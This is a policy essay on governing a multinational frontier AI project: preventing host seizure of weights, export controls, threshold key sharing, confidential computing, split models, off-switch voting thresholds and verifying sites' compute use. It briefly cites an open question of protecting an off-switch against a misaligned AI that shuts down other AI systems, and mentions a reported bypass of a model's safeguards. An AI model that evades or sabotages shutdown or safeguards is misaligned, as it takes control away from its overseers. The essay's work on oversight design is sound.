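Law cannot physically stop a host government from seizing a site, so some planners have tried to ensure that the host would not gain from doing so. The best-known example is the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report after the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own every uranium mine and every plant able to make material for bombs. At the time, the main American plants and laboratories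 were at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and other countries could rely only on America's good intentions.

The argument for spreading the Authority's plants runs as follows:

1. An international plant still has to stand on some nation's territory.
2. The Authority could not defend it against that nation's army. A United Nations guard would be little more than a token.
3. Members must therefore plan for the day when a host seizes its plants, or when the Authority itself collapses.
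4. If several nations have similar plants and stockpiles, the others will still have theirs after one nation seizes its own.
5. The nation that seizes a plant therefore gains no decisive advantage. It also reveals its warlike intent, and the others can respond alone or together.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called for both nuclear plants and stockpiles to be balanced among nations, and said the charter itself should probably contain the plan for where to put them. The international Authority would also keep its stocks as small as was practical and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs, to slow down any nation that seized them.

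Step 4 works only if the other hosts are willing to take over the plants on their soil, so the plan protects nations by letting the Authority break up. A country with no plant would have to rely on an ally that had one. Nobody has tested the argument, because the Soviet Union rejected the revised plan that the United States took to the United Nations later in 1946.

### Would it work for AI?

Accelerators are large, expensive and hard to move, so the argument applies to them fairly well. If five hosts had equal shares, a host that seized its own site would have a quarter as many machines as the other four combined. The balance is much worse in MacAskill's plan for Forethought, which puts half the computing in the United States. If the other eight founders split the rest equally and the United States seized the machines on its soil, it would have eight times as many as any other founder.

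Equal sites may not produce a real balance between members. The international atomic authority proposed in 1946 would have owned all the dangerous plants in the world, so no nation would have had plants of its own to fall back on. Members of an AI project would own many accelerators outside it. Suppose each of five members hosts 100,000 of the project's accelerators and one of them has another million of its own. That member could run copied weights on 1.1 million accelerators, 11 times as many as a member with none of its own. The United States, with about three-quarters of the world's AI computing, would have this advantage in any project it joined.

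Everyone would notice soldiers seizing a nuclear reactor, but a host government could copy an AI model without warning. It could send a trillion-weight model over a business internet line in under half an hour and go on co-operating as if nothing had happened. It could also use the model immediately, whereas a country that seized uranium unsuitable for bombs would first have to process it.

Dispersal is in one respect more effective for model weights than it was for atomic plants, because an owner whose weights are copied still has the originals, while an owner whose plant is seized loses it. If several sites hold complete copies and have people who can run them, no single host can shut the other members out. The other members could also train a successor on their remaining machines, so a stolen model would lose some of its value within a year or so. That would be less reassuring if the stolen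 model could greatly speed up its new owner's research.

Dispersing copies of the weights therefore protects members well against losing access but only weakly against misuse. The two aims also conflict, because each extra copy is one more that a host could take. Members would need technical locks on the weights to protect their access without adding that risk.

### Urenco

Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, has run sensitive civilian technology in several countries for more than fifty years. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, from the natural 0.7 per cent. The same machines could produce material for bombs. According to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026), the company is owned in equal thirds by the British government, the Dutch government, and the German utilities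 RWE and E.ON together.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set the rules for their gas centrifuge collaboration in the Treaty of Almelo, published as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1970). A Joint Committee with one representative from each government makes all its decisions unanimously. The companies run the business, but they need the committee's approval to choose a site for a major plant, export equipment or send technical information outside the three countries. The committee can also give them binding orders.

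None of the three governments may exploit the technology commercially on its own. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies and give them four months to accept. After ten years, any government can leave with a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy, safeguards and weapons stay in force until the parties agree on replacements. An AI treaty could copy the provision that keeps these rules in force almost word for word, because a member that left would take its knowledge with it.

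Urenco's plants are also well balanced. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) and Urenco's *Enrichment services and fuel cycle products* give these approximate capacities, measured in tonnes of separative work, the industry's unit of enrichment effort:

| Plant | Tonnes of separative work a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Almelo, Netherlands | 5,100 | 29% |
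| Eunice, United States | 4,650 | 26% |
| Capenhurst, Britain | 4,500 | 25% |
| Gronau, Germany | 3,400 | 19% |

No host could seize even a third of the company's capacity, and each plant can work without the others. No host has tried to seize any, but this doesn't test the 1946 argument very hard, because all four countries are allies and can buy the fuel they need.

The American plant required its own treaty, which the original three governments signed with the United States in 1992. The plant opened in 2010. The *Treaty of Paris* (2011) set terms for further centrifuge plants in the United States and included France, which by then shared the technology. An AI project that expected to add hosts could avoid some of these later treaties by writing standard terms for new hosts into its founding treaty.

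Urenco's worst failure came through a subcontractor and did not involve a host government. *URENCO 1970‒2020* (Bannink, 2020) discusses in detail the network built by Abdul Qadeer Khan. In the 1970s, Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor that gave him access to centrifuge designs. He took what he had learned home to Pakistan, which used it to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Pakistan still had to spend years building factories and finding parts, whereas someone who stole an AI model would need only enough accelerators to run it.

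### How export controls cross borders

A government can also interfere with sites in other countries. Almost every project would depend on American chips, and the United States controls their export. Its foreign direct product rules extend this control to some goods made abroad with American technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese initiative that plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia accelerators. Although the cluster would be in Japan and serve Japanese industry, it would still be exposed to American decisions about chip exports.

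Under an export ban, a site could keep running the machines it already had, but it could not expand, and spare parts and software updates could become harder to get. If the ban lasted a long time, the project would gradually fall behind the frontier.

#### Chips for allies

American export rules have generally been lenient towards close allies, but they have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have exempted 18 allies from limits on advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries. The 18 included five of the seven founders of the European Future AI Initiative but not Luxembourg or Poland, so partners in one European laboratory would have faced different limits. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it. The older rules that remained required licences for China and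 several dozen other countries, but generally not for customers based in Western Europe, Japan or South Korea.

Brookings lists licence conditions on advanced accelerators among the threats Washington could make if mid-sized countries built their own AI. Their inclusion as a threat suggests they did not generally apply to allies in September 2026. Washington could also tighten the terms on which American cloud companies rent out computing power.

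Allied co-operation now centres on Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing and models. It has 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea. The EU joined in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France. Signing does not grant export licences, which the US Commerce Department issues.

Pax Silica may also limit what its signatories can do together. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that described signing as a commitment incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the letter did not name China, and its wording could also cover an independent project run by American allies. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Members of a new project would be wise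 to ask Washington for its position before ordering chips.

The allies have some leverage, since American companies need European lithography machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory chips. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these supplies, because this could provoke the confrontation the allies want to avoid. It recommends buying from several suppliers, keeping a reserve of accelerators and writing software that can move between machines. A reserve is costly because accelerators lose value in storage, but even a small one would let existing sites replace those that fail.

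Exporting countries could also replace discretion with a published test. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which a country could import leading chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. A project whose hosts were all certified would at least know what it had to do to keep its chip supply. The agreement would still depend on the exporting countries honoring it.

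#### Models and nationality

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to a particular frontier model, the first known case according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing the company's two most advanced models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

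Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could find.

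The June order shows how nationality can divide a workforce. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a project had its hub in the United States and drew its staff equally from the United States and four other countries, a similar order would bar four-fifths of its researchers from their own model, even those working in the United States. Greenberg Traurig warns that indirect access can count too, such as when an internal tool or an AI agent sends requests to the controlled model.

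Such an order would be harder to apply to a project whose legal seat, staff and weights were all outside the United States. But other host countries have their own export laws, and moving weights between countries can count as an export. In reinforcement learning, the training cluster may send new weights to sites abroad every few minutes. No licensing office could approve these transfers one at a time, so the project would need standing permission covering all its sites and staff.

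The Treaty of Almelo offers a model because it requires the Joint Committee's approval only when information leaves the three countries. CERN's agreement with Switzerland is also useful. Under it, Switzerland must admit CERN's staff and guests whatever their nationality, and may not restrict the import or export of CERN's publications. An AI treaty could extend the rule on publications to weights and code that pass between the project's own sites. In return, members would probably insist on common security checks for staff, since the most careless host would put everyone's secrets at risk.

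### Keeping a project civilian

CERN's founding convention has one of the clearest civilian clauses. The organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. The duty to publish helps enforce the ban, because a secret weapons programme would be hard to run in a laboratory that must share its results.

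A frontier AI project could adopt the first and third of these rules, but it could not publish everything, because anyone could then use its weights for any purpose. It would have to keep secrets, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether those secrets were military.

Governments tend to interpret general wording more loosely over time. The European Space Agency's convention limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes", yet its members have come to accept satellites that also serve defence and security. They can argue that watching a border or guiding a rescue helicopter is peaceful. Governments could make the same argument for an AI model that finds flaws in their military networks so that engineers can repair them.

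The Treaty of Almelo is more specific. The three governments promise that the technology will not help any state without nuclear weapons to get them, and that the joint companies will not produce weapons-grade uranium for weapons. The first promise does not restrict Britain's own arsenal. Both promises are workable because inspectors can measure the proportion of uranium-235, which separates most civilian uses from military ones. Power stations usually need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent.

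AI weights have no such property, and inspecting them would not reveal whether a model was being used to plan deliveries of food or of ammunition. A member with a complete copy could also train it further for military work at a laboratory outside the project, while the project's own buildings and staff remained entirely civilian.

Rules on who may use a model, and for what, matter more than whether a site is designated civilian. A charter could list forbidden uses, such as choosing targets or developing cyberweapons, and apply the list to member governments as well as to the project. It could require every ministry to use the model through the project's own service, which would keep records, instead of receiving the weights. It could also require a unanimous vote for any exception, as the Treaty of Almelo does for exports. These rules would have to stay in force after a member withdraws.

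Rules against military use would not settle every case. A defence ministry might use the model for payroll, medical care or translation, and members would have to decide whether that counted as military work. A ban on all use by armed forces would be easier to check, since the project could refuse them accounts. A ban on particular uses would be more acceptable to governments that want help with defence, but someone would have to review the requests, some of which would be secret.

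The civilian label still has some practical value. It may help the project recruit researchers who would refuse to work for an army and bring in countries whose voters would reject a military alliance. It also gives the project's leaders a legal reason to refuse military requests, though this would do little to restrain a host government that already had the model weights.

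## Shared control of the weights and of shutdown

A host government that broke its treaty could keep the machines on its soil and the weights inside them. MacAskill's plan for Forethought has two technical safeguards against this. The weights would be encrypted and divided among the nine founding members, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them, and the leaders of every founding member could use off-switches. He proposes the first safeguard only "if technically feasible", and his draft treaty includes neither.

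### Dividing a key among nine members

It is better to encrypt the whole model with a key, a random number up to 78 digits long, and divide only the key than to cut the weights into nine pieces. If the weights were cut up, members would need all nine pieces to rebuild the model, and each holder would have part of it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing a key, threshold secret sharing, in 1979.

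Suppose, for example, that the key is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The project picks a random line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each member one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two members can work out the line from their points and recover the key. One point is not enough, because a line through it can have any value at x = 0.

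For six of nine, the project uses a curve with six coefficients instead of a line:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the key and the other five coefficients are random. Member 1 receives f(1), member 2 receives f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six points determine the curve. If members 1 to 6 combine their shares, they can calculate the key directly:

s = 6f(1) − 15f(2) + 20f(3) − 15f(4) + 6f(5) − f(6)

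Other groups of six use different multipliers. In practice, computers keep only the remainder after dividing each result by a large prime number. Five members who pool their shares then learn nothing about the key, because every possible key fits those shares equally well.

A threshold below nine also protects the members against accidents. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that in 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void an election because one of its three trustees lost his key and the system needed all three. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) says the association decided to require two keys out of three in future. If each of nine governments had a 5 per cent chance of having lost its share, a system that needed all nine would fail 37 per cent of the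 time, while a six-of-nine system would fail about 0.06 per cent of the time.

Secret sharing works very well for backups. Every member could store a complete encrypted copy of the model, about 2 terabytes for a trillion weights. No member could open its copy alone, but if one host seized the main site, six of the others could restore the model elsewhere. This largely solves the problem that extra copies protect members' access but also give hosts more to take.

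However, the key would divide power differently from the plan's voting rules. The United States could block any major decision by vote, but it would hold only one of the nine key shares, so six other founders could unlock the model without its consent. It would probably ask for extra shares. With four out of twelve, for example, it could keep the others from reaching a threshold of nine.

### Why a running model is exposed

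An accelerator has to decrypt a model's weights before it can do ordinary calculations with them, so a model in daily use is unlocked all day. A model in training is even harder to protect with encryption, because its weights change every few seconds. Six governments can decide when to unlock a model, but once it is unlocked, the key and the weights are in machines that one government can reach.

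Cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted data, but they need far too much computing and communication for a large model. Practical remedies instead try to prevent the host from accessing what is inside the machine, or to ensure that no host has the whole model on its machines.

### Confidential computing

The most developed remedy is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps a program's data secret from whoever operates the machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operator never receives, and the system also encrypts data moving between the processor and the accelerators. Before any work starts, the chips sign a report of the software they have loaded, which someone elsewhere can check. A project could combine this with secret sharing, so that each member's computer would release its share of the key only to chips whose signed report shows they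 are running an approved program.

The performance loss from confidential computing is now fairly small within one server. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, on one server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. They work for Confidential.ai, whose business depends on the technology.

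| Job | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| Running a model, with well-configured software | 1–3% less output |
| Running a model on one accelerator, with standard software | 35–39% less output |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | Steps take 11–13% longer |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | Steps take 24% longer |

The calculations hardly slow down. Nearly all the extra time comes from encrypting messages between chips, and training slows down most because its chips exchange the most data.

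A frontier run needs thousands of servers, and the slowdown at that scale is unknown. The protection stops accelerators in different servers from sending data directly to each other, as they usually do. The data has to go through each server's main processor instead, over an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each accelerator. A new industry standard could restore direct transfers, but it was not yet available on the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested.

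They measured speed and did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker, which is the more serious doubt for a government project. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of commercial accelerators do not claim to protect them against physical attack. Data is unencrypted inside the cores that do the calculations, which makes them an obvious target. A host government could keep the chips in a laboratory for months, while a criminal who breaks into a data centre may have only a few minutes with them.

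Members would also have to trust the chip makers, because the signed reports rely on secret keys that these companies put in the chips. The system that Asad and Grunseid tested used chips from Intel and Nvidia, both American companies. A safeguard against an American takeover would therefore depend on companies that the American government might be able to compel.

### Keys in tamper-resistant hardware

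A stronger design, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), would seal each accelerator in a case with a second processor that controls all data entering or leaving the accelerator. This processor could encrypt weights before they left the case, so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. If sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its keys. It could also permanently disable the accelerator by burning out fuses on it.

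The second processor could also enforce rules, and the owner or a group of states could have the power to change them. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be public, so that governments that distrust one another could all inspect it. Members would still need to watch the factories, because inspecting the published plans might not reveal a flaw secretly added during manufacturing.

No one has built this system for frontier accelerators. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect the first ones to compromise on security. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but warned that most of the mechanisms they studied needed years of research. A project founded now should not assume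 that its first machines will have this protection.

### Models that no site holds whole

The project could also divide the model among its hosts, so that even a host who broke into every chip on its territory would have only part of the model. Pluralis divided its model among participants in its public training run, but a participant could leave, rejoin under another name and receive a different section, and could collect every section by repeating this enough times.

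*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), Pluralis's answer to this problem, describes a way to make sections collected at different times useless together. Suppose one section ends by multiplying its result by 6 and the next begins by multiplying by 5, which multiplies the result by 30 in total. The system picks a random number, say 2, and multiplies the first figure by 2 and divides the second by 2. The figures are now 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. Later it picks 5, and the figures become 60 and 0.5. A thief who took the first section early and the second one late would have 12 and 0.5, which multiply to 6 instead of 30.

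Real sections end and begin with large grids of numbers, called matrices. If V is the last matrix of one section, U is the first matrix of the next and T is a random matrix that can be reversed, the system makes these changes:

V → VT and U → T⁻¹U, so that (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

The holders of the two neighbouring sections then delete T. The whole model still gives the same answers, but each section now fits only the current version of its neighbours. In the networks that language models use, every section depends on the changes at both of its ends. A thief would therefore need all the sections from within three consecutive changes.

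Long and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker collects the whole model over N changes as roughly (N − 2)(3pR)ˢ, where p is the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each section and S the number of sections. If the attacker has 0.1 per cent of the machines and the model has 20 sections with ten copies of each, the chance is less than one in a trillion trillion with a change every 30 seconds for about a year. Without the changes, an attacker that kept rejoining would almost certainly collect the whole model.

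The method adds little overhead. When a model of a billion weights was in use, a change every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to response times, 0.1 per cent to network traffic and 10 per cent to accelerator memory use. In training, a change every 100 steps added 1.6 per cent to the time and less than 1 per cent to memory use. After 10,000 changes, two small language models still predicted text as well as before. Three small models trained with the method finished with almost the same error as those trained without it. The method does not work with some training procedures, including Adam, a common one.

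They also tested the case of a thief who had collected every section, but at different times. The combined model was at first no better than one with random weights. Retraining it to a reasonable standard took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train a model from scratch.

That would deter a small group of volunteers, but it might not deter a government. A state that could pay for a frontier run could also pay for 60 per cent of one, and the saving might be an incentive.

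The method also assumes that each attacker has a tiny share of the machines, but in MacAskill's plan the United States would host half of them. If the system gave out 20 sections at random, with ten copies of each, American machines would have a complete and matching set about 98 per cent of the time.

A government project would have to assign sections by country instead. Suppose five countries hold a model split into five sections, A to E. The first country holds A and B, the second B and C, and so on to the fifth, which holds E and A. Every section is then in two countries, so the model survives the loss of any one country. No two countries together hold all five sections, although some groups of three do. The random changes would still help if a host stole the missing sections from its partners one at a time.

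Dividing a model this way makes it slow to use. Each new token has to pass through all five countries before the model can start on the next. If neighbouring sites are 5,000 kilometres apart, this takes at least 125 milliseconds, so one conversation could produce at most eight tokens per second. A 50,000-token piece of reasoning would take about an hour and three-quarters. The sites could work on many conversations at once, but they would lose the convenience of producing rollouts with a whole model at each site.

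Long and colleagues tested the method only in simulations on a single machine, and did not test attacks that infer secrets from a machine's timing or memory use. They also note that nobody can inspect the complete weights of such a model, which rules out some safety research. A government project would need an agreed way to assemble the model for its evaluators, and the assembly site would need stronger protection than any other site.

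### How many members should it take to stop the project?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight plans for international agreements on controlling AI and found off-switches in four. MacAskill's plan does not specify whether one leader could stop the machines alone.

A shutdown switch that any one member can use gives the best protection against a takeover but is also the easiest to misuse. If each of nine holders had a 1 per cent chance per year of using it wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful stop would be about 9 per cent a year (1 − 0.99⁹) and about 60 per cent over ten years. Requiring several members to act together makes a wrongful stop much less likely, but it also raises the chance that the system is not shut down in an emergency. The table assumes that each holder has a 70 per cent chance of acting in time in a real emergency, and that the holders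 decide independently.

| Members needed | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance that the switch works in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 99.6% |
| 6 | less than one in a billion | 73% |

On these figures, two or three is much better than one or six. In reality, though, the holders would not be independent. Several allies might use the switch together in a trade dispute, and one flaw in its software could let a hacker imitate all nine holders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists open research questions about an off-switch, including how to protect it against hackers and against a misaligned AI that shuts down other AI systems.

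Members could also require more votes for longer stops. Stopping 100,000 H100s for a day would waste $3.6 million to $7.2 million of computing, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. That is a small price for time to investigate, so any one member could be allowed to order a 24-hour pause. Three could extend it to a month, and six could end the training run. Each member would need a limit on how many pauses it could order alone, or it could threaten one before every important deadline.

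### What a switch can reach

The simplest switch cuts a data centre's electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort when inspectors already control the site, because one person can turn off every chip from a single point. But they do not analyse disputes over sovereignty. If Japan's prime minister had a button that cut the power to a data centre in Texas, an American government planning a takeover could disconnect the button first, because the last part of its circuit would be in Texas.

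A shutdown switch would be harder to defeat if the chips stopped by default and ran only while they held a current licence, which the members would have to renew. If a host cut the connection, its chips would stop when the licence expired. Petrie and colleagues suggest renewing licences about every three months, though members could change the interval. Three months is far too long in a takeover, because the host would have about enough time to complete a frontier training run. Daily licences would give the host only a day, but a broken cable could then stop the project's work. Such licences would also need chips that the host could not alter, so they depend on the same unfinished hardware as the protected keys.

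Each site should have its own shutdown switch. If one host seized its data centre, the other members would want to stop that site and keep theirs running. A single switch for the whole project would also disable the machines they needed to train a successor model.

A host could copy the weights before the other members shut down its site, and an off-switch cannot recall that copy. One server is enough to run a trillion-weight model, and a large country has many thousands outside the project. An off-switch is therefore useful for stopping a training run that has become dangerous, or for denying the model to a host that has not yet extracted it. If the host already has the weights, the switch can only remove some of the host's computing power.

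### What protection against a state requires

Members also have to protect the weights from governments outside the project. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five security levels, which the industry now uses widely. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
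|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary passwords, updates and access limits |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on guarded servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Staff use the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
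| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection; supervision of everyone who enters; eight layers |

A frontier project would need SL5, or something close to it. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a model is secure only if it could not be stolen even in a state-level cyberattack. In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

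Their draft standard would be very hard to combine with training across sites. It would keep machines that use the weights in an enclosed network within one facility, with hardware limiting how fast data could leave. At 10 megabits per second, for example, a 2-terabyte model would take more than 18 days to copy out, which gives guards time to notice. Two such networks could not connect directly, so large amounts of data would have to be carried between them on encrypted disks.

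Low-communication training needs much more outbound bandwidth. Even with rare, compressed exchanges, each of five sites training a trillion-weight model would send about 3 gigabits per second. A link that fast could also carry the whole model out in about an hour and a half. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates once a day by disk, at least for reinforcement learning. In pre-training with 20-second steps, daily exchanges would be 4,320 steps apart, whereas DiLoCo's quality was already falling at 1,000. The task force has asked for evidence on whether encryption could make long-distance links safe enough, so this rule may change.

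A government project has some advantages over a company here. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, argues that SL5 needs powers only governments have, such as counterintelligence against foreign spies. It also notes that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, so eight layers at ten sites would be very expensive.

But the government that guards a site is also one of the parties that the shared key is supposed to keep out. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, and warns that security is much harder where a country's own intelligence services may attack targets at home. The 38 methods of attack it lists include bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. A project would therefore need guards and inspectors from several members at every site that holds the weights.

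### More sites, more chances of theft

Each extra site adds buildings, staff and suppliers that a thief could use. A single theft would give the thief the whole model. If each of ten sites had an independent 2 per cent chance per year of losing the weights, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Over five years it would be 64 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single site. MacAskill accepts that involving more countries could make security harder.

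This calculation assumes that all ten sites hold complete, usable copies, but they don't need to. Suppose two sites train the model, with a 2 per cent yearly risk each, three more store encrypted backups, with a 0.2 per cent risk each, and the other five are research offices and data centres that never receive the weights. The total yearly risk is then about 4.5 per cent. Keeping the weights at fewer sites would mean giving up some rollouts and user services that other members could have run.

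Splitting the model helps even more if the sites fail independently. In the five-country arrangement, a thief would need sections from at least three sites, and the chance of that would be below 0.01 per cent a year. But sites that run the same software have the same flaws. If one flaw let a thief into every site at once, ten complete copies would be little riskier than one, while a split model would lose most of its advantage. Using different suppliers at different sites would therefore do more to protect a split model than a model stored in full at every site.

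A site with no weights still has information worth stealing. A later RAND report covers the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and are much harder to contain than weights. A rival could learn how the project trains its models from a research office that has never held the weights, then build its own model for less money.

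## Checking what each site is doing

A site can guard the weights perfectly and still cheat its partners. It might rent out accelerators that it promised to the project, skip part of its training and invent the results, or slip something harmful into the shared model. The other members therefore have four questions to answer:

- Are the declared accelerators there?
- Did they do the work that the site reported?
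- Was the site's contribution to the shared model honest?
- Does the member have other computing that it has not declared?

A site's hardware, training job and data each need to be checked with separate evidence. A site can have every accelerator in place but run the wrong job, or train exactly as instructed but on poisoned data.

### Why partners have an easier task than rivals

Most research on this subject concerns rivals, such as the United States and China under a treaty. Baker and colleagues, for example, plan for a government whose chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers might all help it deceive the inspectors. The inspectors would also have to confirm that a model obeys the rules without learning anything useful about it, which requires equipment that both sides trust, and very little of it exists.

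Members of one project own the model together, so a verifier can read the code, the data and the logs. The project's job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, already records which job ran on which accelerators and for how long. The project needs most of these records anyway to credit members for the computing time they pledge. It can also require the same software at every site, buy the accelerators itself and post staff from other members to each site.

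However, the host state still controls the building, and local staff could alter the scheduler's records, so partners also need independent evidence, though less than rivals do.

### Counting the machines

The simplest check is for inspectors to compare a list of serial numbers with what they find in the racks. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, provided inspectors can enter the data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable today, but notes that inspection is labour-intensive and not continuous.

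Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. A seal breaks visibly when someone opens a door, though it doesn't stop them. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on seals, but seals would work less well on racks of accelerators, which need constant repairs. At the rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 47 unexpected interruptions a day, mostly from faulty accelerators or memory. Legitimate repairs would keep breaking seals on individual racks, so it makes more sense to seal the exits that staff rarely use, film the others and record every accelerator that leaves for repair.

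Baker and colleagues suggest tracking a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. A project that buys its own machines could do this cheaply, because it would know every chip's serial number from delivery. Every chip in the national supercomputers that members already own would have to be counted when those machines joined.

### Measuring power and traffic

An accelerator can be present and busy with somebody else's work. One way to detect this is compute accounting, in which the verifier compares the time a site's accelerators were running with the time its declared jobs should have taken:

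hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × share of peak speed achieved)

Suppose a site runs 20,000 H100s for 30 days, or 14.4 million accelerator-hours, and reports 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. At 40 per cent of the H100's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that training should take 11.8 million hours. The remaining 2.6 million hours would be enough to run about 3,600 accelerators on other work all month. But the training might instead have run inefficiently, at only 33 per cent of peak speed, which would account for all the hours.

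This uncertainty is the method's main weakness. According to Baker and colleagues, accelerators can run at anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their peak speed, depending on the job and the software. Power meters help, because different jobs draw power in different patterns, but they do not give an exact count of operations. A project can reduce the uncertainty by running the same job at several sites and comparing their speeds. If five sites have identical machines and software, and four reach 40 per cent of peak speed while the fifth reaches only 33 per cent, the fifth site's staff have to explain the difference.

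More precise results require more sensors. One sensor per accelerator would keep errors small, while one per rack would be much cheaper but leave more room for undeclared work.

The verifier could also record the data that passes between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would copy a cluster's traffic for later checking, but the design is still schematic. At 100 gigabytes per second, one connection between servers would fill a 1-terabyte disk in 10 seconds, so the device could keep only random samples. Recording traffic between individual accelerators would require redesigning some of the fastest parts of the machine.

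Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler use of the network for sites that should only run models. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only very slow connections outside each group. The slow connections would have enough bandwidth for text but too little for the updates needed in a large training run. They think engineers could probably build this with minor changes to existing equipment. It would suit a site that serves users, though a site producing rollouts would need enough bandwidth to receive new weights.

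### Reports from the chips themselves

Accelerators could also report on their own work. Chips with confidential computing already sign a report of the software they have loaded. That software could then sign a certificate for each job, recording the code and data the job used. The chip could keep a permanent count of its certificates so the verifier would notice a missing one.

Signed reports from the chips would in principle give the clearest view of any method, but members would have to trust the chips' security. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Some flaws are in the hardware, which software updates cannot fix. At $30,000 per accelerator, replacing a site's 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion. Signed reports are worth collecting where the chips already support them, but a project should not rely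 on them alone.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The most direct way to check a calculation is to repeat it. Repeating an entire training run would double the cost, so researchers have developed ways to repeat a random sample, starting with a method called proof-of-learning. A project could apply it like this:

1. While it trains, a site regularly saves a checkpoint, meaning the current weights and the other numbers it needs to continue. It also lists the data it uses next.
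2. It calculates a fingerprint of each checkpoint, a short number that would change if anyone altered the file, and sends it to a record that all members hold.
3. After the site has submitted its fingerprints, a random draw picks which segments of the run to check.
4. Another site loads the checkpoint from the start of a chosen segment and repeats the training steps with the same data.
5. The verifier compares the weights at the end with those the first site saved.

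The fingerprints stop the site from rewriting its history once it knows which segments the verifier has chosen.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, each check misses with probability 1 − f. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

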